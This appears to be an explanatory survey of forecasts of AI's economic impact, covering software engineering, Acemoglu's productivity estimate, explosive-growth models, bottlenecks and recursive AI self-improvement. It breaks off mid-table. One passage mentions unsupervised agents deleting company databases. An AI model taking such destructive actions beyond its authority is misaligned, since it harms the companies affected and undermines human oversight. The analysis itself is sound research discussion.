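Since early 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor have focused more on particular occupations. Software engineering is the most useful test case because AI is very capable at it, people have adopted AI quickly, and few regulations limit its use. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June 2026), they divide the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone has checked and will take responsibility for. They argue that AI greatly speeds up the coding but has little effect on the other two parts.

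Their best evidence comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI agents led to about eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases, the finished versions that go out to users. The gap is about as large as their account implies. Narayanan puts writing and debugging code at perhaps a third of the work before AI. If that third became eight times faster and the rest stayed the same, a project would take

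$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{8} \approx 0.71$$

of its former time, so developers could finish about 41% more projects. Instant coding would raise this only to 50%. The comparison is rough, since an agent may simply write longer code than a person would, but it shows how a huge gain in one part of a job can produce a modest gain overall.

Narayanan and Kapoor also find little sign of mass replacement. New York State asks companies that announce large layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one company, Nespresso, had said yes, for 46 of roughly 25,000 workers, though these answers are self-reported. Economists at the Federal Reserve find that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that slowdown continued for ten years, employment would be about a quarter lower than it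 would otherwise have been.

People still have to check AI systems' work partly because the systems are unreliable. Narayanan explains that an agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, so a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing on any task, which would make it nearly useless without supervision. His team measured how consistent agents are, how well they cope with small changes, whether they recognise their own failures and how much damage those failures do. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose steeply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

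More reliable AI could therefore shrink the "deliver" part of the job, and better judgment could shrink the "decide" part. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think these changes would make much difference. They expect people to delegate easier decisions and move on to harder ones, because software keeps becoming more complex. They also argue that societies can choose to keep people accountable through law, liability and professional norms, however capable AI becomes.

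The latter argument is partly a recommendation, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their view is as much a prescription as a prediction. The argument would fail as a prediction if companies gained a large advantage by removing human checks and nobody stopped them. Narayanan and Kapoor treat stories of unsupervised agents deleting company databases as rare exceptions, but they admit that nobody has good data on how often people use AI for high-stakes work without proper supervision.

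Faster work does not always create much value, either. *at a glance*, an index of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, lists a February 2026 piece on why AI will not automatically make legal services cheaper. Part of the problem is competition between opposing sides. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to produce twice as many documents, neither client is better off.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, does not try to trace how AI spreads. He asks how much it could save on the things the economy already does. His method is a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics that links a saving in one activity to the productivity of the whole economy:

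$$\text{productivity gain} \approx \text{share of the economy's tasks affected} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

Productivity here means total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined. The logic is the same as for a household budget. A family that spends 10% of its income on heating and cuts that bill by 20% saves 2% of its income.

Acemoglu begins with an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of the economy's tasks. He assumes that using it will be profitable for 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. To estimate the saving, he averages the results of two early experiments, one on writing and one on customer support, and gets 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4%. The ten-year gain is then

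$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066 = 0.66\%$$

or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high. The experiments used tasks that are easy to learn, with clear measures of success, and allowing for harder tasks brings his estimate down to about 0.53%.

The formula makes it easy to see how much depends on each input.

| Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
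|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 9.2% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| 4.6% | 28.8% | 1.3% |
| 9.2% | 28.8% | 2.6% |
| 19.9% | 28.8% | 5.7% |

In the last row, businesses use AI for every task Acemoglu originally estimated it could affect, and they save twice as much as he assumed. The gain is still less than 0.6% a year. A critic who expects a much larger gain therefore has to argue that AI will affect far more of the economy, or that the formula leaves out something important.

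The first objection is well founded. The two experiments used AI systems from early 2023 or before, when the best models could manage tasks of only a few minutes. The 23% figure comes from a study of computer vision, not of the language models people now use at work. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's formula but uses newer studies and a wider range of affected occupations. Still, the inputs would have to be far larger to produce a dramatic result. A 10% gain over ten years, for example, would require something like a 25% saving on 40% of the economy's tasks.

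The second, more fundamental objection is that Acemoglu's headline figure covers only savings on existing tasks, while AI may also create new tasks and speed up research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that he claims to assess AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. The post suggests that productivity growth could double simply because more fields of research come to rely on computing power. A higher growth rate would add to productivity every year, whereas making a task cheaper raises it once.

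Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board, give some support to this objection. They find that generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) is both a general-purpose technology and an "invention of a method of invention", like the compound microscope. But they warn that economies have historically been slow to absorb revolutionary technologies, so even large gains could arrive slowly.

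Acemoglu's ten-year window matters as much as his inputs. An economist in 1890 who used his method to estimate how much electric motors would add to factory productivity by 1900 would have got a small number that was about right for 1900 but much too low for the 1920s. Acemoglu's estimate is a good reason to doubt that cheaper routine work alone will cause an economic boom within a few years. But even if every input is correct, it is little help in predicting how large AI's effects will eventually be.

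### What would count against the ordinary view

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three people who co-wrote AI 2027. All five expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet. They also agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until what they call strong AGI arrives. This standard is much stricter than ordinary AGI. It requires systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate with each other at least as well as the best people, and do almost everything faster and more cheaply.

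Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within about a decade of the joint essay, but they do not expect this to happen. They think developers cannot build strong AGI in a laboratory by scaling up language models, because the system would have to learn from the real world at the real world's pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

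Benchmark scores cannot show which camp is right. All five authors thought that AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, so both sides expected the saturation of METR's tasks. Individual failures do not help much either, since all five would not be surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight in 2029.

Changes in the later stages would be more informative. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would look weaker if companies began to hand whole jobs to AI, including making decisions and checking the work, and did better than competitors that kept people involved. It would also look weaker if reliability rose as steeply as accuracy, or if a major industry reorganised around AI in three or four years. If a system trained entirely in a laboratory then mastered unfamiliar jobs as quickly as a new employee, that would contradict their claim about learning from the real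 world. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their testing project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform parts of the economy, although they think such abilities may not be enough on their own to do so.

They consider recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI, the development most likely to prove them wrong. Narayanan now says that the framework holds unless a discontinuity of this kind occurs. He does not think self-improvement would automatically lead to superintelligence, since new medical treatments, for example, would still need clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years. But we cannot determine how likely such a discontinuity is from the history of electricity, because electric motors did not design better motors.

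## Could AI change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did?

The Industrial Revolution raised the growth rate of the world economy roughly tenfold. Davidson (2021) asks in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* whether AI could do the same. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss the idea of transformative AI this century. By his figures, annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%.

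| Yearly growth of world output | Time to double | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 2,300 years | 0.3% |
| 0.3% | about 230 years | 3% |
| 3% (roughly the average since 1900) | about 23 years | 34% |
| 30% | about 2.6 years | nearly fourteenfold |

Explosive growth usually means growth of at least 30% a year. A decade at that rate would expand the economy as much as 89 years at 3%. But AI could match the Industrial Revolution without growth that fast. At 10% a year, which China managed for long periods while catching up with richer countries, world output would grow more than a hundredfold in fifty years. At 3%, the same increase would take about 160 years.

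### Ten thousand years of growth

Two historical trends point to very different futures. One is steady growth in the United States, where income per person has risen by about 2% a year since 1870. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an essay by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who points out that electrification, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that period without changing the long-run growth rate. The US may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2%.

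The other trend is accelerating growth over ten thousand years. Davidson's colleague David Roodman found that a simple curve called a power law fits estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. On this curve, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. For example, if doubling the size of the economy doubled its growth rate, an economy growing at 3% would become infinite in about 33 years. Roodman's curve reaches infinity by 2047. Output cannot be infinite, so the curve has to fail eventually. The growth rate has been roughly constant since about 1900, rather than rising as the curve implies.

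Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, used this history in his 2021 blog series *The Most Important Century* to argue that the steady growth people now take for granted is brief and unusual. It cannot last very long by historical standards, because 2% annual growth for another 8,200 years would multiply the economy by more than $10^{70}$, probably more than the number of atoms in the galaxy.

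However, nobody measured economic output in the distant past, so the figures come mostly from rough population estimates and assumptions about how little people lived on. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that such data are too unreliable to distinguish a smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps, such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Forecasters could extrapolate a smooth acceleration, but separate jumps might each have had their own cause, in which case the date of the last one would be of little use in predicting the next.

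Davidson puts more weight on the steady trend for the near future, because its data are better, and more on the long acceleration for the distant future. The old data are good enough to show that growth rates can change enormously, so growth need not stay at 2%, but not good enough to predict when the next change will come.

### Workers that an economy can build

The case for explosive growth is stronger if it rests on a mechanism instead of past growth trends. Output depends on capital (machines, buildings and computers), labour and ideas. An economy can turn some of its output into more capital, but not into more workers.

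Davidson argues that before about 1880, new ideas raised output, higher output supported a larger population, and a larger population had more ideas. This loop broke when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and growth soon stopped accelerating. AI that could replace people in both production and research would restore the loop. Companies could spend their revenue on more AI workers, which would produce more output and more ideas. Acemoglu's ten-year estimate leaves this loop out.

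*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments for and against, works out how strong the loop would have to be. Doubling every worker and machine should double output, since a company could build a second copy of each factory. New ideas raise output further because any number of factories can use the same one. Good ideas become harder to find, and estimates from US data suggest that doubling research spending eventually raises productivity by only about 25%. But doubling workers, machines and research spending together would still multiply output by 2 × 1.25 = 2.5, so the economy would have more than twice as much to reinvest.

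More generally, growth accelerates if

$$\beta + r > 1$$

where a 1% increase in all the physical inputs raises output by $\beta$%, and a 1% increase in research spending eventually raises productivity by $r$%. If $r$ is 0.32, as the US data suggest, $\beta$ only has to be above 0.68. The result does not depend on perfect copies of factories, but it does require AI to replace people in nearly all their work.

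If AI workers were cheap enough, they could cause explosive growth even without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that matching a human brain takes $10^{15}$ operations a second, and hardware that fast cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. If the economy invested a fifth of its output, it could grow by more than 30% a year, because a digital worker would produce far more value than it cost to build.

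This calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. Some estimates of the brain's computing needs are ten times higher, and at those levels explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. The calculation also ignores the cost of robots and assumes that AI software becomes as efficient as the brain. But hardware costs were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate a tenfold underestimate of the brain's needs would delay the result by about eight years.

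### Why a few remaining tasks could hold growth back

The most important objection is that AI may leave some essential tasks to people, and that these tasks would limit the gains from automating the rest. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls them weak links. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate. Jones adds that weak links may slow the benefits of AI without slowing the risks, since damage to one link can break the whole chain.

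In a 2019 paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed how such bottlenecks could keep growth modest even when machines do most of the work. As automated goods become cheaper, people spend a larger share of their income on what machines cannot do, so rapid progress affects a shrinking part of the economy. But the paper also allows for explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

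How much bottlenecks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks are like ingredients in a fixed recipe, where extra flour is useless without more eggs. Every task is essential while the elasticity is below one, though a shortage does less harm as the elasticity rises, and at one or above no task is essential.

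Suppose the economy consists of $n$ equally important tasks and the elasticity is 0.5. If $x_i$ is the amount of work that goes into task $i$, output is the harmonic mean of these amounts:

$$Y = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{x_1} + \frac{1}{x_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{x_n}}$$

At first every $x_i$ is 1, so output is also 1. Now suppose AI makes a share $s$ of the tasks free and supplies unlimited amounts of them. Their terms in the denominator fall to zero, which leaves $n(1-s)$ terms. If the same number of people work on each remaining task as before, output can rise to at most

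$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

times its original level. A journey with ten legs of equal length works the same way. Making nine of the legs instantaneous shortens the journey to a tenth, but going even faster on those nine would not help.

The limit is much higher if the people AI replaces move to the remaining tasks. Each of these tasks then gets $1/(1-s)$ times as many workers, and output can rise to at most

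$$\frac{1}{(1-s)^2}$$

times its original level. For any elasticity $\sigma$ below one, the limits are $1/(1-s)$ raised to the power $\sigma/(1-\sigma)$ if labour stays where it was, and to the power $1/(1-\sigma)$ if it moves. The table gives both limits for two elasticities.

| Share of tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.3, labour stays | Elasticity 0.3, labour moves | Elasticity 0.5, labour stays | Elasticity 0.5, labour moves |
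|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Both sides of the debate use this arithmetic for bottlenecks, but their results differ widely because they use different inputs. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that if cognitive work worth a third of the economy became infinitely productive, output would rise by only about 18%. They assume an elasticity of 0.3 and that labour doesn't move. Erdil and Besiroglu get a hundredfold increase by assuming that AI takes over 90% of tasks, that labour moves, and that the elasticity is 0.5.

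The elasticity is hard to measure. Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how well capital can replace labour in the United States. Jones and Tonetti point out that this differs from the elasticity between tasks, because companies can respond to higher wages by automating more tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu's range may therefore make bottlenecks look weaker than they are.

An accountant could retrain as an electrician or a nurse, but it would take years, and not everyone could do it. Output would therefore probably start near the lower limit and move towards the higher one as workers changed jobs.

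A large increase also has to happen quickly to count as explosive growth. A hundredfold rise averages more than 30% a year only if it takes less than about 18 years, and over fifty years it averages about 10% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that the rise could be slow, and that assuming unlimited AI labour exaggerates its size. They estimate that all the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

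### Cognitive industrialization

Genewein and colleagues describe a way AI labour could become abundant even if the best AI systems stop improving. They call it cognitive industrialization, by analogy with mechanical industrialization. Machines made cloth so cheaply that it became a standard commodity, and the same could happen to the mental work that AI can already do.

Their calculation starts with two trends. Computing power per dollar has grown by about 1.5 times a year for six decades, and improved algorithms reduce the computing needed to run a model of a given ability by about three times a year. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold each year. A workload that costs $1 billion today would then cost

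$$\frac{\$1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{4^{10}} \approx \$954$$

after ten years. It would already have fallen to about $244,000 after six years and $15,000 after eight. Prices for a given benchmark score have recently fallen even faster, by 5 to 13 times a year depending on the study, although part of that comes from competition between suppliers.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that tasks such as generating hundreds of mathematical manuscripts at once, or translating 500,000 lines of software into another programming language in under two weeks, could become cheap. If investment in hardware also kept growing at its recent pace, total effective computing power would rise about ten-billion-fold in a decade. Companies could then run about ten billion copies of an AI system for every copy they can run now, which is more copies than there are people on Earth.

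Genewein and colleagues give several reasons why costs might fall more slowly. Useful work might increasingly require newer and larger models. Companies might use much of the extra computing power for AI research. In cybersecurity, cheaper AI would lead both attackers and defenders to use far more of it, so it might not save either side money. But the basic idea holds even if the numbers are far off. If costs only halved each year, the $1 billion workload would still cost less than $1 million after ten years.

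Whether this would transform the economy is less certain, because a falling price soon stops mattering if AI keeps doing the same tasks. If AI does a third of all tasks, the elasticity is 0.5 and other workers stay in their current tasks, then quadrupling the supply of AI labour would raise output by 33%. Multiplying the supply by sixteen would raise output by 45%, and even an infinite supply would raise it by only 50%. If the supply quadrupled every year, the first two years would therefore produce about nine tenths of the possible gain, and the remaining eight years of the decade would add little.

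Cheap AI would have a much larger effect if it also expanded the range of tasks that machines can do. Some tasks may be impractical for AI today only because a system would need a thousand attempts and another system to check them, which would cost too much. Cheaper computing would make that approach practical for tasks whose results are easy to check. It would help much less with tasks that have unclear instructions or require somebody to take responsibility for a decision.

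### What recent economic models predict

Jones and Tonetti's preliminary paper is unusual because it fits a model of automation to historical data before using the model to look ahead. In their model, automation can speed up research as well as production, so machines help create the ideas behind better machines. They conclude that at least 87% of US private-sector productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if companies had stopped automating new tasks that year. In their view, automation raises productivity mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve much faster.

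They then simulate two futures. In one, AI continues the pattern of automation in the private sector since 1950. Growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Assuming that people must always do some of the work makes almost no difference for the first 75 years. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median forecast in each of five groups is also 2.5%, but for US growth by 2030.

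In the other future, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. These dates are not forecasts, because the simulation begins with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual US trend, and Jones and Tonetti treat the two futures as extremes with reality somewhere between them.

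The model's weakest point is its measure of past automation. Jones and Tonetti themselves call it "heroic", because they asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far companies had automated them in different years. ChatGPT's figures imply that machines in the private sector improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than labour. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. The model's dates depend on this measure, but its general conclusion that bottlenecks slow growth does not.

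In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, largely because automation could come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. This disagreement is more about AI than economics. Jones and Tonetti's model bases its pace of automation on the past, so it cannot show whether AI will suddenly be able to do many more jobs. That depends partly on whether AI speeds up its own development, which the next section considers.

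Explosive growth would not necessarily make workers richer. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data make machines better at the tasks they already do and let them take on new ones. In the model, output grows explosively, but wages stagnate in the long run. The Industrial Revolution eventually raised wages a great deal, but AI might not, even if it changed output as much.

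### Physical, legal and social limits

Faster thinking cannot hurry some physical work, such as running clinical trials or building power stations. General-purpose robots may also take much longer to develop than software that does office work. Erdil and Besiroglu consider such delays one of the better arguments against explosive growth. If delays spread a ten-thousandfold rise in output over 80 years, for example, growth would average about 12% a year. But in 2023 they thought the longest plausible delay between AI's first large economic effects and full automation was 30 to 40 years.

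Energy and land will eventually limit growth, but the economy is still far from those limits. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that people have built on only about 1.5% of habitable land. The economy could therefore grow roughly a hundredfold even if each unit of output needed as much energy and land as it does now. However, people might not be able to build the power plants fast enough. The fastest growth Erdil and Besiroglu cite is a single burst of about 15% a year in China, half the rate that explosive growth requires.

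Governments could also slow growth by restricting the training of large AI models or requiring people to supervise AI in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last, because a country that allowed AI could gain great wealth and military power. They compare the rules to Britain's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which were meant to keep its industrial technology at home from the 1780s to the 1840s. Smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

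That history is better evidence about whether a country can stop a technology from spreading abroad than about whether it can limit the technology's use at home. A hospital could not easily hide an AI surgeon from its own regulator. Rules that require human approval also would not have to stop AI altogether to create a bottleneck like the one in the table. Keeping even 10% of tasks for humans would be enough, although output could still rise a great deal.

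Demand could have a similar effect because people sometimes want a human to do the work. Computers play better chess than any person, but audiences still pay to watch human champions, and many people may prefer a human therapist or teacher. Erdil and Besiroglu think such preferences would protect perhaps 5% to 10% of today's tasks. Even in a pessimistic case, with 25% of tasks protected and an elasticity of one third, output could rise eightfold if labour moved to those tasks. That growth would be explosive if it took less than about eight years.

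Another question is who would consume so much. A growing human population adds consumers as well as workers, but AI workers might not consume anything, so output per person would have to rise enormously. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that most people are far poorer than the richest people in their own societies, so there is plenty of unmet demand. This is reasonable for housing, travel and medical care, but it assumes that most people would have the income to buy them.

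Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if AGI arrives this century, there is about an even chance of explosive growth before the century ends. They warn against confidence in either direction because the growth models they use are untested in such conditions.

### How to tell whether explosive growth has begun

Erdil and Besiroglu count growth as explosive once world output in a year is more than 30% above that of any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes recoveries from wars and recessions. But economists can use this test to identify explosive growth only after it has arrived, so they also look for earlier signs.

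In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed several tests of whether computing and AI were about to make economic growth accelerate sharply, which he called a singularity. If computers were beginning to replace labour throughout the economy, productivity growth should speed up and capital's share of national income should climb towards 100%. Computers and software should also make up a growing share of all capital. Most of the tests came out negative, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate today's AI systems, so the tests are now more useful than his original results.

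Capital's share of income is hard to interpret. In Jones and Tonetti's data for US private business, it rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, which is the direction Nordhaus's test requires. But most of that period came before generative AI, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause. A stable share would not rule out faster growth. In the middle case of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, people always do some work but the share of tasks they do shrinks towards zero, and growth accelerates even though capital's share hardly changes.

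Slow growth at first would also be weak evidence against an explosion later. Suppose companies automate 1% of all tasks each year, the elasticity is 0.5, and workers move to the remaining tasks. By the formula above, output would grow by 2% in the first year, 4% in the 51st and 31% in the 93rd, because each new task automated would be a larger share of the tasks that still need workers. Growth would stay below 3% for the first three decades, so an economist looking only at output could easily mistake this economy for an ordinary one.

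## Could AI speed up its own development?

That slow start depends on companies automating the same share of tasks every year. The pace could be much faster if AI systems did the research that makes AI better. Each generation would then help to build the next, and changes that might otherwise take most of a century could take a few years. This recursive self-improvement would largely determine how soon AI's biggest effects could arrive and how long people would have to prepare, but not how large those effects would eventually be.

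The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as Klainerman recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The writer Vernor Vinge later predicted that such machines would produce better successors at ever shorter intervals, until history reached a "singularity" beyond human understanding.

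AI that helps improve AI might not cause an "intelligence explosion", although I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Each improvement helps researchers find the next one, but the next one is usually harder to find, so progress speeds up only if the help grows faster than the difficulty.

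### How the feedback loop works

Software efficiency is how much AI ability developers get from a given amount of computing power. When it doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. The parameter $r$ is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. One more doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the last. But the last doubling also gave the project twice as many researchers. The time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is therefore

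$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

At $r = 2$, each doubling of software efficiency takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. At $r = 1$ every doubling takes the same time, and at $r = 0.5$ each takes twice as long as the last. The table shows the effect of these differences if the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient.

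| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | about 510 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | about 12 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | about 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | about 20 months |

The previous section used an $r$ of 0.32 for the whole US economy. At that value, the software loop would fizzle out almost immediately, because a loop that runs on software alone needs an $r$ above 1 to accelerate. The economy could still accelerate because it can also build more machines.

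### Estimates of r

Cunningham and colleagues estimate $r$ by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if efficiency has been growing at a steady rate. They take an estimate that efficiency triples each year, assume that research effort has also tripled each year, and get an $r$ of 1, which is exactly on the threshold.

They also list other published estimates of efficiency growth. The table applies the same method to each, still assuming that research effort triples every year. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data.

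| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 | 3.3 times |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 1.15 times |
| Pretraining, the estimate they use | 3 times | 1 | the same |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 0.92 times |
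| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 0.70 times |

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) are a little more optimistic about the strength of the loop. They say that doubling research effort has generally more than doubled efficiency in various kinds of software, and they give a software loop a roughly even chance of accelerating. The spread in the table makes it hard to justify much more confidence in either direction.

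The data on software progress and research effort are poor. Researchers cannot observe software efficiency directly, so they usually estimate its growth as the progress that extra computing power does not explain. AI companies publish very little about their research spending, and their total headcount is a weak guide to how many people do research. Some of the measured progress may also depend on growing hardware, because many of the best new methods help large models much more than small ones. If companies stopped adding computers, those methods might stop producing gains. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the pattern may instead exist because researchers expected more hardware and so looked for methods suited to large models. In that case, they might find different methods if hardware stopped growing.

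Another problem is that $r$ reflects a period in which companies added both researchers and computers, whereas a loop with fixed hardware would add only researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. Suppose experiments account for half of what research needs, so that doubling the researchers alone multiplies total effort by only $2^{0.5}$, an increase of about 41%. Then an $r$ of 1 would behave like an $r$ of 0.5, and the loop would slow down sharply.

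### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to AI research and development in its R&D Automation Index, which uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At the fourth level, AI "collaborates" with people and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At the fifth, it "leads" and can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the sixth, it is fully autonomous and needs no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the collaborative level or above, but none was fully autonomous.

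Anthropic reported these figures itself, and its own models did the rating. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. The rise from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change in ability. If many tasks were just below the "leads" level in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to it.

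Research has sped up much less than the index might suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its engineers added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. There is a similar gap on GitHub between code written and finished releases. One reason for the gap at Anthropic is that human review has become the bottleneck, as The Decoder reports.

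AI has made faster progress on research tasks with a known answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results when given its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Anthropic has also compared models with its own researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, against 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This is evidence that models' judgment is improving, but the test covered individual decisions and was again the company's own.

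Independent evidence on complete projects is less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two projects are too few to measure a success rate.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. This claim is also self-reported, and it is hard to reconcile with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, unless the intern is meant to succeed only some of the time. More generally, if the length of real tasks that AI handles reliably has hardly grown, as Naam argues, then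 rapidly rising benchmark scores are weak evidence that research is speeding up.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues combine several of these figures to test how strong the loop currently is. In their data, raising a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by one point takes about 15% more computing power, or an equivalent gain in software efficiency. If $r$ is 1, a model that scores one point higher therefore has to make research about 15% more productive to produce another point of progress. If it raises productivity by less than that, the gains shrink from one generation to the next unless companies keep adding people and computers.

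They estimate the actual effect by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff said in a survey that a recent model made them about four times as productive. Attributing that whole gain to the 16 points gives

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9% per point. This is well below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, each point would add only about 4%. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, though it appears to be getting stronger. OpenAI, for example, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

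The conclusion is reasonable but depends heavily on $r$. If $r$ were 2.1, as the highest estimate in the table implies, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would be enough. The two largest uncertainties could also bias the result in opposite directions, since inflated survey answers would make the loop look too strong and too low an estimate of $r$ would make it look too weak.

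Watching the speed of progress would not quickly settle whether AI can speed up its own development. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "reproduction number" for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that more than replace it. AI development could pass that point before anyone noticed an acceleration, just as an epidemic can begin with a handful of cases. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, for example because companies are spending more on hardware.

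### Four pathways to superintelligence

Self-improvement is only one way AI could go from matching people to far exceeding them. Genewein and colleagues describe four, which could all operate at once and reinforce each other.

| Pathway | What would happen | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more computing power, more data and larger models | How much ability the extra scale buys |
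| New methods | Researchers replace or greatly extend today's way of building AI | Nobody can predict when breakthroughs will come |
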